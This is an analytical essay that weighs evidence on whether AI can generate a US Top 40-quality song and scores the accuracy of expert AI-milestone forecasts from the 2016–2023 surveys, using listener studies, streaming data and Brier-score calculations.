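Listeners who don't know which songs are AI-generated often like those songs at least as much as human ones. The AIME study collected 15,600 comparisons between clips from various generators and human recordings from Jamendo. *TuneJury* (2026) reanalyzed a tenth of these comparisons and found that two early versions of Suno (v3 and v3.5) won 67% to 69% of their comparisons, while the human recordings won 59%. But the human recordings were mostly by amateurs, and a song that a major label has chosen as a single would be much harder to beat.

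*Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment with pop and electronic dance songs that varied whether a song was AI-generated and whether the listener knew how it had been made. Listeners rated the AI songs higher on average. The working paper *When Music is Made by AI* gives the sample as 1,248 German speakers, which is large enough that chance differences in who took part are unlikely to explain the result. The result still depends on which AI and human-made songs the researchers chose.

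People have a much lower opinion of AI music in general than of the AI songs they hear. In *Listeners say they hate AI music* (University of Dayton, 2026), Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe report that 88% of consumers prefer human music in the abstract. After a minute of listening, however, people rated the same AI-generated song equally highly whether it was labeled "AI" or "human-made". A similar test with poetry didn't produce this result, so the sound itself seems to overcome the prejudice.

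Listeners' beliefs about who made a piece of music may still affect how much they like it in some settings. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025) tested calm and upbeat music without labels. Of the listeners who preferred the AI-generated calm track, 94% thought a person had composed it. The researchers conclude that these listeners preferred music they believed to be human, but the listeners may also have liked one track better and then assumed that a person had composed it.

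All the comparisons with human music that specify a version of Suno used old ones. Tests of newer versions mostly compare generators with one another. *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) describes a blind test in which 50 people with music-making experience split almost evenly between a new Chinese generator and Suno v5.5. *YuE2* (2026) reports expert comparisons in which the YuE2 generator's best-of-eight setting roughly tied with Suno v5 overall but lost to v6. This is indirect evidence that v6 is better than v5, and so that the older studies understate what generators can do now, but it doesn't show how v6 compares with a hit.

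### Would listeners play the songs again?

A song needs repeat plays to do well on a streaming chart. In the 2024 experiment by Friedrichsen and colleagues, listeners who didn't know how the songs had been made were more likely to say they would replay the AI ones. When the researchers disclosed the use of AI, people became less interested in hearing the song again and less willing to pay for it. Pop listeners accounted for most of this effect, which matters because so much of the Top 40 is pop.

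In their journal article *Liking Without Endorsing*, Edelblum and Poe similarly found that even people who enjoyed a song were less willing to replay or share it if they thought it was AI-generated. The university puts the reduction at 15% to 25%.

This penalty makes a chart entry less likely, but it is weak evidence that AI can't make songs good enough to chart. A label doesn't change how a song sounds, and a record company could avoid the penalty by not disclosing the use of AI. The larger problem is that people in these experiments only said what they would do, and saying you would replay a song is very different from playing it forty times in a month.

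Streaming data show what people actually do, but are harder to interpret. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had a fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a separate survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. Many people therefore save AI songs without realizing it, although a single track in a whole library was enough to count toward the 57%.

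AI-generated songs account for a small share of listening. In November 2025, Deezer said AI tracks made up about 0.5% of its streams and that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent, so genuine listening to AI tracks may have been as low as 0.15% of all streams. By the same calculation, the minimum for 2026 is 0.15% to 0.45%, so genuine listening may have grown little while daily uploads rose from 50,000 tracks to nearly 90,000.

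Rareform Audio's *AI Music Slop* summarizes a University of Chicago study of Spotify that supports the same conclusion. Between January and May 2026, 92.7% of AI tracks got a negligible number of plays, and only 1,632 tracks (0.27%) earned more than $1,000. Many human releases fail too, and many AI uploaders publish in bulk without trying to build an audience. Because these figures describe the typical AI upload, they are weak evidence about whether the best AI songs could reach the Top 40.

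### Why a good song can miss the charts

Even a song that people would gladly replay may never become popular. The clearest evidence is the Music Lab experiment, an online music market that Salganik, Dodds and Watts of Columbia University ran between October 2004 and March 2005. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) reports that 14,341 people took part, most of whom came from a website for teenagers and young adults. They could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free.

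The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. In each run, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others each entered one of eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people, where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so each song had eight separate chances to become popular.

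People who couldn't see the download counts couldn't copy one another, so Salganik and colleagues used their downloads as a measure of each song's quality. The best songs by this measure seldom did badly in the eight worlds, and the worst seldom did well. Songs in between could finish almost anywhere. In Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated*, Watts gives the example of a song that came first in one world and fortieth in another.

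The team measured this unpredictability by comparing a song's share of all downloads between every pair of worlds and averaging the differences. Suppose a song gets 10% of the downloads in one world, 4% in a second and 1% in a third. The differences are 6, 9 and 3 percentage points, so its unpredictability is their average, 6 points. With eight worlds, there are 28 pairs to average.

Some variation would occur even if nobody copied anyone. In the first run, each world had only about 830 downloads, or 17 per song, so a few people could change the rankings. To allow for this, Salganik and colleagues randomly split the group without download counts in half 1,000 times, and found that the worlds differed from each other significantly more than the halves did. In the second run, the worlds listed songs in order of popularity, which made the results more unequal and less predictable.

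The researchers expected social influence to be much stronger in the real market, which has far more than 48 songs, as well as advertising, radio and famous artists. If they were right, no level of quality guarantees a place in the Top 40, so "good enough" has to mean that a song would have a realistic chance of getting there with a typical release.

### What one hit among millions would show

The number of attempts affects how much a single hit would prove. If every song has the same chance of reaching the Top 40, then:

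expected hits = songs released × chance per song

Deezer had detected more than 42 million AI-generated tracks by October 2026, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content Deezer* (Wendel, 2026). The chances in this table are assumptions, since nobody knows the real figure.

| Assumed chance per song | Expected hits from 42 million songs | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 42 | almost 100% |
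| 1 in 10 million | 4.2 | 98.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.42 | 34% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.042 | 4% |

Suppose a mediocre song has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming a hit because of a joke, a dance craze or plain luck. About four of the 42 million songs would then become hits without being especially good, so one hit would be poor evidence of quality. Now suppose somebody released 100 AI songs and five reached the Top 40. With the same odds, luck would produce an average of 0.00001 hits from 100 songs, so it couldn't plausibly explain five. A high hit rate would be much stronger evidence of quality than one hit, even though the survey item requires only one.

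The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from the lack of a known Top 40 hit. If the average AI upload had a 1 in 14 million chance, we would expect three hits, and the chance of getting none would be only 5%. The average chance is therefore probably no better than 1 in 14 million. But this average includes millions of tracks that nobody promoted, many of them uploaded to collect fraudulent royalties.

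A more useful figure would be the hit rate among AI songs with a serious release. If there have been 1,000 of these and none has reached the Top 40, their average chance of doing so is probably below 0.3%, which would be disappointing. If there have been only 20, the chance could be as high as about 14%, which might be no worse than that of many human singles. Nobody has published a count, but 20 seems closer to the truth than 1,000 because the major labels have been reluctant to release AI music.

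### How much do people contribute?

Choosing the best of many outputs can make an unreliable generator look good. If one in every 200 songs is good enough, someone who generates 500 has a 92% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰). That person still has to recognize it, and software is not yet much help, according to tests in *APEX* (2026), a paper on predicting the popularity of AI songs. A simple rule based on predicted likes scored 0.518 for agreement with listeners' preferences, where guessing would score 0.5, and the best method mentioned scored 0.642.

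So a hit might depend heavily on someone's skill at choosing songs. The generator still has to produce a good song for that person to choose, and human musicians also discard most of what they write, often with advice from producers and labels. Editing makes it harder to judge what the generator can do than selection does. If someone replaces the weak lines, rebuilds the chorus and sings over the worst passages, the finished song may be good enough even if none of the system's own songs were.

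An existing audience, such as Fenix Flexin's, helps a song get attention but doesn't make it better. AI acts can also find listeners without a famous artist. *Is there a "mind" behind the music?* describes The Velvet Sundown, a "synthetic music project" that had over a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025.

Promotion can create popularity that then sustains itself. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up to Music Lab with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' popularity rankings so that unpopular songs appeared to be the favorites. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Human hits also benefit from promotion, so counting it against an AI song would be unfair unless the song got much more of it than a typical Top 40 release.

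### The verdict as of December 2026

"Rubberz", which reached No. 58, is the best argument that AI can make a song good enough for the Top 40. If Medasin is right that Treblo made the whole track, the same recording could plausibly have reached the Top 40 with more promotion, a bigger name or a less hostile reception. It wasn't an isolated success, since Friedrichsen and colleagues date the first AI-generated song in the German charts to August 2024. In a blind listening experiment in 2024, participants liked AI pop at least as much as the human songs, and generators have improved since then.

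One reason for doubt is that no AI-generated song is known to have reached the Top 40, despite tens of millions of uploads. None of the listening tests described here is known to have compared AI songs with current hits, and being preferred to an amateur recording or mistaken for one is a much lower standard than matching a hit. Hits are also exceptional by definition, so a generator could make better songs on average than most people and still never produce one that millions want to hear again. "Rubberz" might not be a fair example, because its makers may have done more of the work than Medasin thinks, and Fenix Flexin already had an audience.

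The case that AI-generated songs are good enough is stronger than the case that they are not. The lack of a Top 40 hit has several explanations besides quality, such as takedowns, listeners' dislike of the AI label and the small number of serious releases. The lack of a fair comparison with hits leaves the question open but is not evidence against AI. There is about an 85% chance that AI systems can now produce a song good enough for the US Top 40. This figure is a judgment, and it assumes that a person may choose among the outputs but may not rewrite or re-record them. The chance that a generator can do this with most of its songs is far lower.

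The date when AI systems became good enough is less certain than whether they are good enough now. The first such system most likely appeared in 2025, though 2024 and 2026 are both plausible. The one-year allowance in the survey's definition of "feasible" moves the date earlier. If Treblo made "Rubberz" and the song was good enough when it came out in June 2026, the milestone was probably feasible by the middle of 2025.

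## How accurate were the forecasts?

Under the capability reading, the 2016 forecasts for a Top 40 song ranged from about right to 13 years too late. Under the chart reading, the earliest forecast was too early, and it is too soon to judge the rest.

The table compares each survey's 50% dates with both readings. The capability reading uses an assumed feasibility date of mid-2025, a year before "Rubberz" came out. That date could be wrong, since it depends on the song being good enough and on Treblo having made it.

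| Forecast | 50% date | Chart reading | Capability reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, fixed probabilities | mid-2026 | Too early | 1 year late |
| 2016, combined (original method) | late 2027 | Undecided | 2.5 years late |
| 2016, fixed years | mid-2036 | Undecided | 11 years late |
| 2016, combined (newer method) | late 2038 | Undecided | 13 years late |
| 2019, fixed probabilities | spring 2025 | Too early | About right |
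| 2019, combined (original method) | start of 2028 | Undecided | 2.5 years late |
| 2019, combined (newer method) | early 2031 | Undecided | 5.5 years late |
| 2022, median answer | 2029 | Undecided | 4 years late |
| 2023, combined (original method) | 2033 at the latest | Undecided | Probably late, by 8 years at most |

The 2022 date comes from Scott Alexander's article in Asterisk. The 2023 forecast would be on time only if researchers had expected the song within about two years, which seems unlikely. The question in the 2019 survey was about a real hit, so it is fairer to judge its three dates by actual chart results.

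The chart column could change at any time. On November 30, 凤凰网's *杀入Billboard，单曲播放量3500万次，4人团队小众App正凭“免费无限”改写AI音乐？* (2026), an article about Treblo, still described "Rubberz", at No. 58, as the first confirmed AI-generated song on the Hot 100. If an AI-written song reached the Top 40 in early 2027, the combined forecast from 2016 would be off by less than a year, and the fixed-years forecast would be more than nine years too late.

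The accuracy of a forecast depends on what counts as reaching the milestone. The median forecast from the 2016 fixed-probabilities form was mid-2026. If the songs that Suno's users made in 2024 were already good enough, the milestone was feasible by 2023 and the forecast was about three years too late. If "Rubberz" was the first song that was good enough, the forecast was a year too late, which is fairly accurate for one made a decade ahead. If only a chart entry counts, the forecast was too early, because there had been none by mid-2026.

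Under the capability reading, the 2022 respondents' forecasts were less accurate than the 2016 group's on the same form, although they were made six years closer to the event. The median date moved from 2026 to 2029 for a Top 40 song and from 2026 to 2027 for the Taylor Swift milestone.

Judging a forecast by its 50% date is harsh, since even a good forecaster should expect the event to come earlier half the time and later half the time. The 2016 group given the fixed-probabilities form put a 10% chance on the event happening by 2021 and a 90% chance on it happening by 2036, and mid-2025 is well inside that range.

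### Brier scores for the two songs

The fixed-years answers are easier to score, because they put a probability on a deadline that has now passed. In 2016, the median respondent gave the Top 40 milestone a 27.5% chance of being feasible within ten years, and the Taylor Swift milestone a 60% chance. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

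The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. For the Top 40 milestone, the two possible scores are:

- met by mid-2026: (0.275 − 1)² = 0.526
- not met by mid-2026: (0.275 − 0)² = 0.076

| Forecast for mid-2026 | Probability | Score if met | Score if not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40, fixed years | 27.5% | 0.526 | 0.076 |
| Taylor Swift, fixed years | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
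| Either song, fixed probabilities | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful benchmark. The 27.5% forecast scores much better than that under the chart reading and much worse under the capability reading.

Under the capability reading, the score is more likely to be 0.526, because there is a roughly 85% chance that AI systems can now produce a good enough song. Weighting the two possible scores by their probabilities gives about 0.46. A recent South Korean hit slightly strengthens the case that the milestone has been met. 快科技's *力压当红K-Pop女团！AI歌曲首次登顶韩国音乐榜* (2026) reports that a song by the AI music project MEOMURU reached number one on the streaming service Melon's chart on November 13, with more than 22.9 million plays. But the article describes the song as AI-assisted, and Korean listeners may want different things from American ones.

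Because of the one-year allowance for feasibility, a good enough song that appears in the first half of 2027 would still be evidence that the milestone was feasible by mid-2026.

The Taylor Swift forecast is harder to score. It can't be read as a forecast about chart success, and none of the listening tests described earlier asked experienced listeners to tell a particular artist's new songs from AI imitations. Some people did mistake "I Run" for a Jorja Smith song, but they weren't listening closely for a fake. The item allows any artist, including one who is easy to copy, so the milestone has probably been met and 0.16 is the likelier score. If so, the same survey's forecasts were accurate for one song and inaccurate for the other under the capability reading.

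### Whose forecast was it?

These scores are for the median forecast, so they don't measure how accurate each forecaster was. For example, if three people gave the milestone chances of 5%, 27.5% and 90%, the median would be 27.5%, but their individual scores would be very different.

| Forecast | Score if met | Score if not met |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.903 | 0.003 |
| 27.5% (the median) | 0.526 | 0.076 |
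| 90% | 0.010 | 0.810 |
| Average of the three scores | 0.479 | 0.296 |

If the milestone isn't met, the median forecast looks excellent, even though the average person did worse than a coin flip. If it is met, the median does slightly worse than the average person, and one of the three people was almost exactly right. So a score of 0.526 would not mean that machine learning researchers in general had failed to anticipate AI songs, because half of those on the fixed-years form gave the milestone at least the median probability, and some may have given it far more.

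The same problem is worse when several tasks are considered together. Grace and colleagues asked a different random group about each milestone, so the 32 medians come from 32 overlapping sets of people. Together, the medians don't represent any one person's views, so their accuracy doesn't show how well any individual forecast.

### What one milestone can prove

An event with a 27.5% chance should happen about one time in four, so it is mildly surprising if the Top 40 milestone has been met. Even a forecaster whose probabilities were perfect would score 0.526 on more than a quarter of forecasts like this.

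The outcome is only weak evidence about the researchers' judgment. Suppose the well-informed answer in 2016 was either 27.5% or 60%, and both seemed equally plausible beforehand. The milestone was 0.60 ÷ 0.275 = 2.2 times as likely to be met if 60% was right. Its being met therefore raises the chance that the researchers were too cautious from 50% to 69%, which is too small a change to conclude that they were.

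A run of such surprises would be much stronger evidence. If ten unrelated milestones each had a 27.5% chance, the odds against all ten happening would be about 400,000 to 1. But AI milestones are related, because one new system can meet several at once. The judges for Alexander's Asterisk article ruled that ChatGPT alone met five. Thirty-two milestones therefore provide less evidence than 32 independent events would, but far more than a single milestone.

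### Levermore's scoring of the whole survey

Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research organization Rethink Priorities, scored all 32 milestones from the 2016 survey. He counted a milestone as met if an AI system had publicly passed it by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. He compared these results with what respondents had expected to be feasible five and a half years after the survey, to allow for the extra year in the definition of "feasible". He used only the fixed-probabilities form because none of the dates on the other form had arrived.

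Levermore judged that 10 milestones had been met, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, and estimated that the experts had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21. He concluded that they had done fairly well, and that their score would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to happen 1.5 times as fast (0.29).

Levermore counted both song milestones as unmet. The median respondent had given each a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 10. Levermore rounded down to the nearest probability that respondents had been given, so he scored each as a 10% forecast of something that didn't happen, which gave 0.01. This made the experts look more accurate. Counting the milestones as unmet still seems right for that date, since the best public song generator at the time was Jukebox, whose songs had weak melodies and no choruses.

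His published table has enough detail to rebuild the total:

| Forecast after rounding | Milestones | Met | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.2125. Nearly three-quarters of the error comes from six milestones that arrived sooner than the experts thought likely, including writing simple Python code and transcribing speech. Levermore worried that his rounding was unfair to the experts, but drawing straight lines between the three points for each milestone instead gives a similar result, 0.22.

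The experts predicted roughly how many of the 32 milestones would be met, but they added little by predicting which would come first. Someone who knew only that about 10 would be met, and gave each one a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21.

Levermore did find that the experts had some skill at this. When he randomly shuffled their forecasts among the milestones, the score rose to 0.31. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles, with his rounding, is about 0.27. The experts' real advantage was therefore a little over half as large as in his comparison.

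A few debatable decisions could also change the conclusion. Moving one 10% milestone from unmet to met adds 0.80 to the total error and 0.025 to the score. One such change happened within days of publication. According to *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a copy of the post with readers' comments, Levermore changed his mind about StarCraft and about AI explaining its moves in games, and the score went from 0.19 to 0.21. StarCraft was a 50% forecast, which scores the same whether or not it is met, so the whole change came from the milestone about explaining moves.

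Two more of his decisions are open to challenge:

- **High school essays.** Levermore judged this milestone unmet because he found no good evidence of an essay written entirely by ChatGPT getting high marks. A commenter had a history teacher grade one, and it got 5 out of 9. After GPT-4 came out, he wrote that he thought it met the standard, and that it would be reasonable to count it because the model seemed to have been finished by February 2023.
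- **Atari games.** Levermore counted the milestone of beating professional testers at all Atari games as unmet. Zhang and colleagues counted it as met in March 2020, when DeepMind published a system called Agent57.

If both milestones count as met, the score becomes 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% for everything. The finding that the experts did fairly well therefore depends on how those two milestones are judged.

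The date of the review matters too. In an earlier count, up to January 1, 2022, Zhang and colleagues found that only two of the milestones had been met. The 2016 respondents had expected 3.92, with a 95% interval of 1 to 7, so the shortfall could easily be due to chance. A little over a year later, Levermore found that one more milestone had been met than the experts had expected. He used a looser standard, but ChatGPT had also come out in the meantime.

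### Alexander's review in Asterisk

Alexander reviewed the same survey in Asterisk in June 2023, using a simpler method. He compared the median forecast year for each milestone with the year it happened, if it had. By his count, the experts had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and he called their overall view of the pace of progress "just right". They had been badly wrong only about the video game Angry Birds, which they had been 90% sure AI would master by then.

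He treated the songs differently than Levermore did. Both had a median forecast of 2026, so he listed them as still to come and didn't count them for or against the experts. Seven other unmet milestones had the same median, including assembling any LEGO set and winning a 5-kilometer race. Leaving them out was reasonable, but it makes a review partway through the period hard to interpret, because a milestone that comes early counts as an error immediately, while one that comes late counts only after its forecast date has passed.

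The 2022 survey did much worse in his review. Nine milestones happened earlier than its respondents predicted, and none happened later. For eight of the nine, respondents had given less than a 10% chance of such an early date. They expected that AI would not play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, but his judges thought a system called Pluribus had reached that level in 2019. If the Top 40 milestone was feasible by mid-2025, the 2029 forecast was also too late.

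### What has changed since 2023

By mid-2026, the median dates for 28 of the 32 milestones had passed, counting the 15 that were due in 2026. In a new review like Alexander's, the Top 40 song would count as slightly earlier than forecast under the capability reading and late under the chart reading.

The largest changes would be in mathematics. AI systems now prove research-level theorems and perform as well as the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for university students. The 2016 median forecasts for these milestones were 2066 and 2051. It is debatable whether AI proves such theorems "routinely and autonomously", as the survey item requires, but errors of 25 to 40 years would make it hard to keep calling the 2016 forecasts just right.

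Many respondents chose ten years for their 50% date, so Levermore's rounding turns 19 of the 32 medians into 50% forecasts at the ten-year mark. Each of these scores 0.25 regardless of what happened. Both song forecasts are among them, so the argument over whether AI has written a Top 40 song no longer affects the score.

The result then depends on 13 milestones, nine with a 90% forecast and four with a 10% forecast. Levermore judged five of the nine unmet in 2023: phone banking, folding laundry and three video game tasks, including Angry Birds. Assuming both mathematics milestones count as met and the other two milestones with 10% forecasts don't, the experts' overall score for the decade is 0.20 if AI has since managed all five tasks and 0.33 if it has managed none.

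The fixed-years answers are a better test of accuracy because respondents chose the probabilities themselves and the medians differ between tasks. The ten-year answers, including the 27.5% and the 60% for the two songs, could be checked for the first time this summer.

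## What explains the errors in the forecasts?

If the milestone is met once AI is able to write a Top 40 song, most of the forecasts were too late. The evidence best supports two explanations: respondents had only a rough idea of the date, and they didn't expect methods from language models to work so well for music. There is little sign that they thought creative work was especially hard.

### Did respondents have a date in mind?

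People gave different answers depending on the form of the question, which suggests that many made up an answer on the spot. Writing in Asterisk, Alexander argues that they picked whatever number of years sounded reasonable. He compares this to Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts tend to put transformative AI about 30 years away, regardless of when they are made.

If he is right, the wait should stay about the same from one survey to the next. If people had a fixed date in mind, it should get a year shorter every year. The median wait for a Top 40 song was 10 years in 2016 and 7 years in 2022, halfway between no change and the 4 years that a fixed date would have given. The typical task also fell halfway, with its forecast date moving three years later over the six years between surveys.

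The dates in Alexander's table for 2022 also look like rough guesses. Of the 32 medians, 16 are exactly five years after the survey and six are exactly ten. The five-year tasks include winning at poker, which his judges thought AI could already do, and folding laundry, which it couldn't. Respondents also expected to wait 4 to 10 years for the five milestones that ChatGPT met about three months later.

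The two forms of the question went to different people, though, and both groups put the same three tasks last, which suggests the answers weren't pure guesswork. Of the 20 tasks for which Zhang and colleagues give the 2016 answers to both forms, these three had the longest median waits on the fixed-probabilities form and the lowest median chances within ten years on the fixed-years form: proving publishable theorems (50 years and 5%), matching the best Putnam contestants (35 years and 5%) and writing a New York Times bestseller (30 years and 1%). If both groups had ranked the tasks at random, the chance of the same three coming last on both forms would have been 1 in 1,140.

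Researchers agreed much less about tasks in the middle, such as the Top 40 song. It was one of eight tasks with a median predicted wait of exactly ten years. The 18 people who answered on the fixed-years form gave it anything from a 0% to a 100% chance by 2026, and the middle half of their answers ran from 12% to 78%. About a quarter of them gave it at least a 78% chance, so some researchers expected AI songs this soon.

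Rough guessing explains why the forecasts varied so much, but not why they were too late, since a rough guess can be too long or too short. A guess of ten years made in 2016 turned out to be about right for the song. By 2022 the technology was much closer, and a guess of seven years was too long. This may be why the later group did worse even though it had more information.

### Did they know too little about music?

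Few of the respondents are likely to have worked on music or audio. If this was the main cause of their error, they should have made better forecasts on subjects they knew well, but there is little evidence that they did. Sorting unfamiliar images into groups and writing simple Python code are both close to a machine learning researcher's daily work. Alexander's judges decided that AI could do both by 2021, yet the 2022 respondents' median forecast for each was 2025. That is an error of four years, the same as for the Top 40 song if it became feasible in mid-2025.

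Respondents presumably knew most about their own job. Yet in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date for fully automating the work of an AI researcher moved about 22 years earlier, according to the appendix to the 2023 paper by Grace and colleagues. The date for truck drivers hardly changed. At least one of the two forecasts for AI researchers must therefore have been far off.

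Experience didn't clearly affect the forecasts either. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that neither citations nor seniority predicted when a researcher expected AI to outperform humans at every task. The finding doesn't show whether senior researchers were more accurate.

Knowing about unreleased music systems would have helped forecasters. In fall 2019, a few people at OpenAI knew about an unpublished system that could generate full-length songs. But 82% of the 2016 respondents worked in academia, and in 2023 people in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as researchers in general. So the surveys tended to miss the people most likely to have this knowledge. Including more of them probably wouldn't have changed the averages much, since most people in industry don't work on music.

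Surveying audio researchers and record producers alongside machine learning researchers would be a better test. The 2023 questionnaire asked which area of AI each person had worked in longest, but only about 250 people considered the Top 40 item, and probably very few of them specialized in audio.

### Did they miss methods from other fields?

Song generators improved when developers borrowed transformers from language models and noise removal from image generators. Anyone who looked only at the music systems of the day would have missed this. If respondents did this, their forecast dates for writing should have moved much earlier as language models improved, while their dates for songs changed less.

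The bestseller milestone is a useful comparison because it also involves creative work and a ranking. The Decoder reports the combined forecast for that milestone as about 2038 in the 2022 survey and 2030 in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts also gives about 2030 for the later survey.

| Survey | Bestseller, original method | Bestseller, newer method | Top 40 song, original method | Top 40 song, newer method |
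|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | mid-2049 | 2059 | late 2027 | late 2038 |
| 2019 | late 2034 | early 2034 | start of 2028 | early 2031 |
| 2022 | about 2038 | not published | graph only | not published |
| 2023 | about 2030 | not published | 2033 at the latest | not published |

By 2019, forecasts put the bestseller about 15 years closer with the original method and 25 years closer with the newer one. They put the song no closer with the original method and eight years closer with the newer one. The medians in Asterisk differ in the same way. Between 2016 and 2022, the median for the bestseller became earlier, moving from 2046 to 2032, while the median for the song became later, moving from 2026 to 2029.

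Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress in language models may explain the change in the bestseller forecast. There are several reasons to be careful about this:

- The forecast for the Putnam contest came 29 years closer in the same period, although it is a test of mathematics.
- The forecasts for translation and for a history essay moved one to two years later, even though language models were directly relevant to both. The essay task had also become harder, changing from a high school essay to a ten-page college one.
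- In the randomization test, about 5.5% of shuffles produced a gap between the 2016 and 2019 bestseller forecasts at least as large as the real one, so even a change of 25 years narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance.
- Only one person answered the bestseller question both times, and that person's wait for a 50% chance rose from 50 years to 70.

In 2016, the theorems, the Putnam contest and the bestseller had the latest median dates, and by 2022 those medians had come closer by far more than any others. Some of this is regression to the mean. When only about 30 people consider a task, an unusually late date partly reflects unusually pessimistic respondents. The next group will probably be less extreme, so the date will tend to come closer even if researchers in general haven't changed their minds.

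Under the original method, the forecast date for the bestseller also became about three years later between 2019 and 2022, even though OpenAI had released GPT-3, a much more capable language model, in 2020. The 2022 survey returned to asking about longer periods, which may have encouraged later answers. This is another sign that the form of a question can affect forecasts as much as the technology does.

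The change from 2022 to 2023 is better evidence because the wording and the periods stayed the same. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The forecast for the bestseller moved 6.1 years earlier, the largest change among the 32 repeated tasks. The second largest, 5.0 years, was for giving good answers to questions with no definite answer, which is also a writing task. The forecast for the Top 40 song moved 2.6 years earlier, only one year more than the average task. Respondents seem to have become much more optimistic about text but not much more so about music, as this explanation predicts.

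The connection between chatbots and computer-generated singing is easier to see now than it was in 2022. A chatbot that writes good essays isn't obviously evidence that a computer will soon sing well. The stronger criticism of the forecasts is that Jukebox was already using a language model's methods to generate singing, although probably few of the respondents knew about it.

### Did they think creative work was especially hard?

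Respondents gave the bestseller a much later date than other tasks, but they did not do the same for the songs. If they thought creative work needed some human quality that machines lacked, they should have put the songs much later too. In the original combined forecast from 2016, the Top 40 song was 11.4 years away, only about two years more than the typical task, and 22 of the other 31 tasks had earlier dates.

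The table compares these 2016 waits with the change in respondents' 50% answers between 2022 and 2023. A negative number means the date moved later.

| Type | Task | 2016 wait (years) | Years earlier in 2023 than in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative and media | New York Times bestseller | 33 | 6.1 |
| Creative and media | Top 40 song | 11.4 | 2.6 |
| Creative and media | Taylor Swift imitation | 10.8 | 2.4 |
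| Creative and media | Speech that passes for a voice actor | 9 | 1.9 |
| Creative and media | Video of a scene from a new angle | 11.6 | 1.9 |
| Physical | Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| Physical | Assemble any LEGO set | 8.4 | −0.4 |
| Physical | Fold laundry | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| Science and mathematics | Prove publishable theorems | 43.4 | −0.1 |
| Science and mathematics | Match the best Putnam contestants | 33.8 | 2.9 |
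| Science and mathematics | Work out a virtual world's physical laws | 14.8 | −3.5 |

In 2016, respondents thought that imitating Taylor Swift would take only about two years longer than imitating a voice actor. They seem to have treated a song as an ordinary technical problem of moderate difficulty. The long wait they predicted for a bestseller may have had more to do with its length, since a novel has to stay coherent for hundreds of pages, while a song lasts a few minutes.

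The 2023 survey has more direct evidence. Grace and colleagues asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last for AI to automate fully. Computing and mathematics came first with 91 answers, the natural and social sciences second with 77, and the category that includes the arts, entertainment, sports and media fifth with 39. More respondents therefore saw their own kind of work as hard to automate than saw the arts that way. Opinion could have been different in 2016, before image generators became popular.

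Forecasts for creative and media tasks changed more than the others between 2022 and 2023. The average change was 3.0 years for the five creative and media tasks, 1.3 years for the three physical ones and −0.2 years for the three in science and mathematics. Without the bestseller, the creative average falls to 2.2 years. But the forecast for the running race changed more than the forecast for either song. Most of the individual estimates are also very uncertain. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the theorems forecast runs from seven years later to seven years earlier.

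The pattern was different between 2016 and 2019. By the newer method, the forecast date for mathematics moved earlier by more than the date for songs, the date for LEGO moved earlier by about as much (seven years), and the date for laundry moved two years later. So researchers did not become steadily more optimistic about creative work in particular. None of the surveys asked when AI would be able to create an original picture, which would have been the best comparison.

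### Did they have the charts in mind?

Some respondents may have pictured an actual hit and given a later date because they expected labels, radio stations or listeners to resist it. The Taylor Swift milestone, which doesn't involve a chart, gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Its forecast date ranged from the same as the Top 40 song's to more than ten years earlier, depending on the survey and the method, though some of that gap could exist because imitation is technically easier.

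The 2019 survey is a second test because it explicitly required a song that reaches the Top 40. If people had expected the music business to resist, this requirement should have produced later dates, but it didn't. The bestseller question also changed, from a novel or short story good enough to make the list to a novel that reaches it, and that date came much closer. Either many people had already pictured real hits and bestsellers in 2016, or they gave little thought to the music and publishing industries in both surveys.

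The bestseller forecast makes the second possibility more likely. Publishers and readers can resist an AI-written novel just as labels and listeners can resist an AI-written song. If respondents had thought mainly about this resistance, a better chatbot probably wouldn't have changed their forecast by six years in 2023.

There may be no error to explain for forecasters who meant a chart entry, because a forecast of 2029 could still be right, or even too early.

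### Did other forecasters do better?

Machine learning researchers have no special training in forecasting, so people with a good record of predicting events might have done better. Alexander looks at this using Metaculus, where the site gives more weight to users who have been right before. Vasco Grilo, a forecaster, compared the site's predictions on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula based on how often something has happened so far:

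probability next time = (times it has happened + 1) ÷ (chances it has had + 2)

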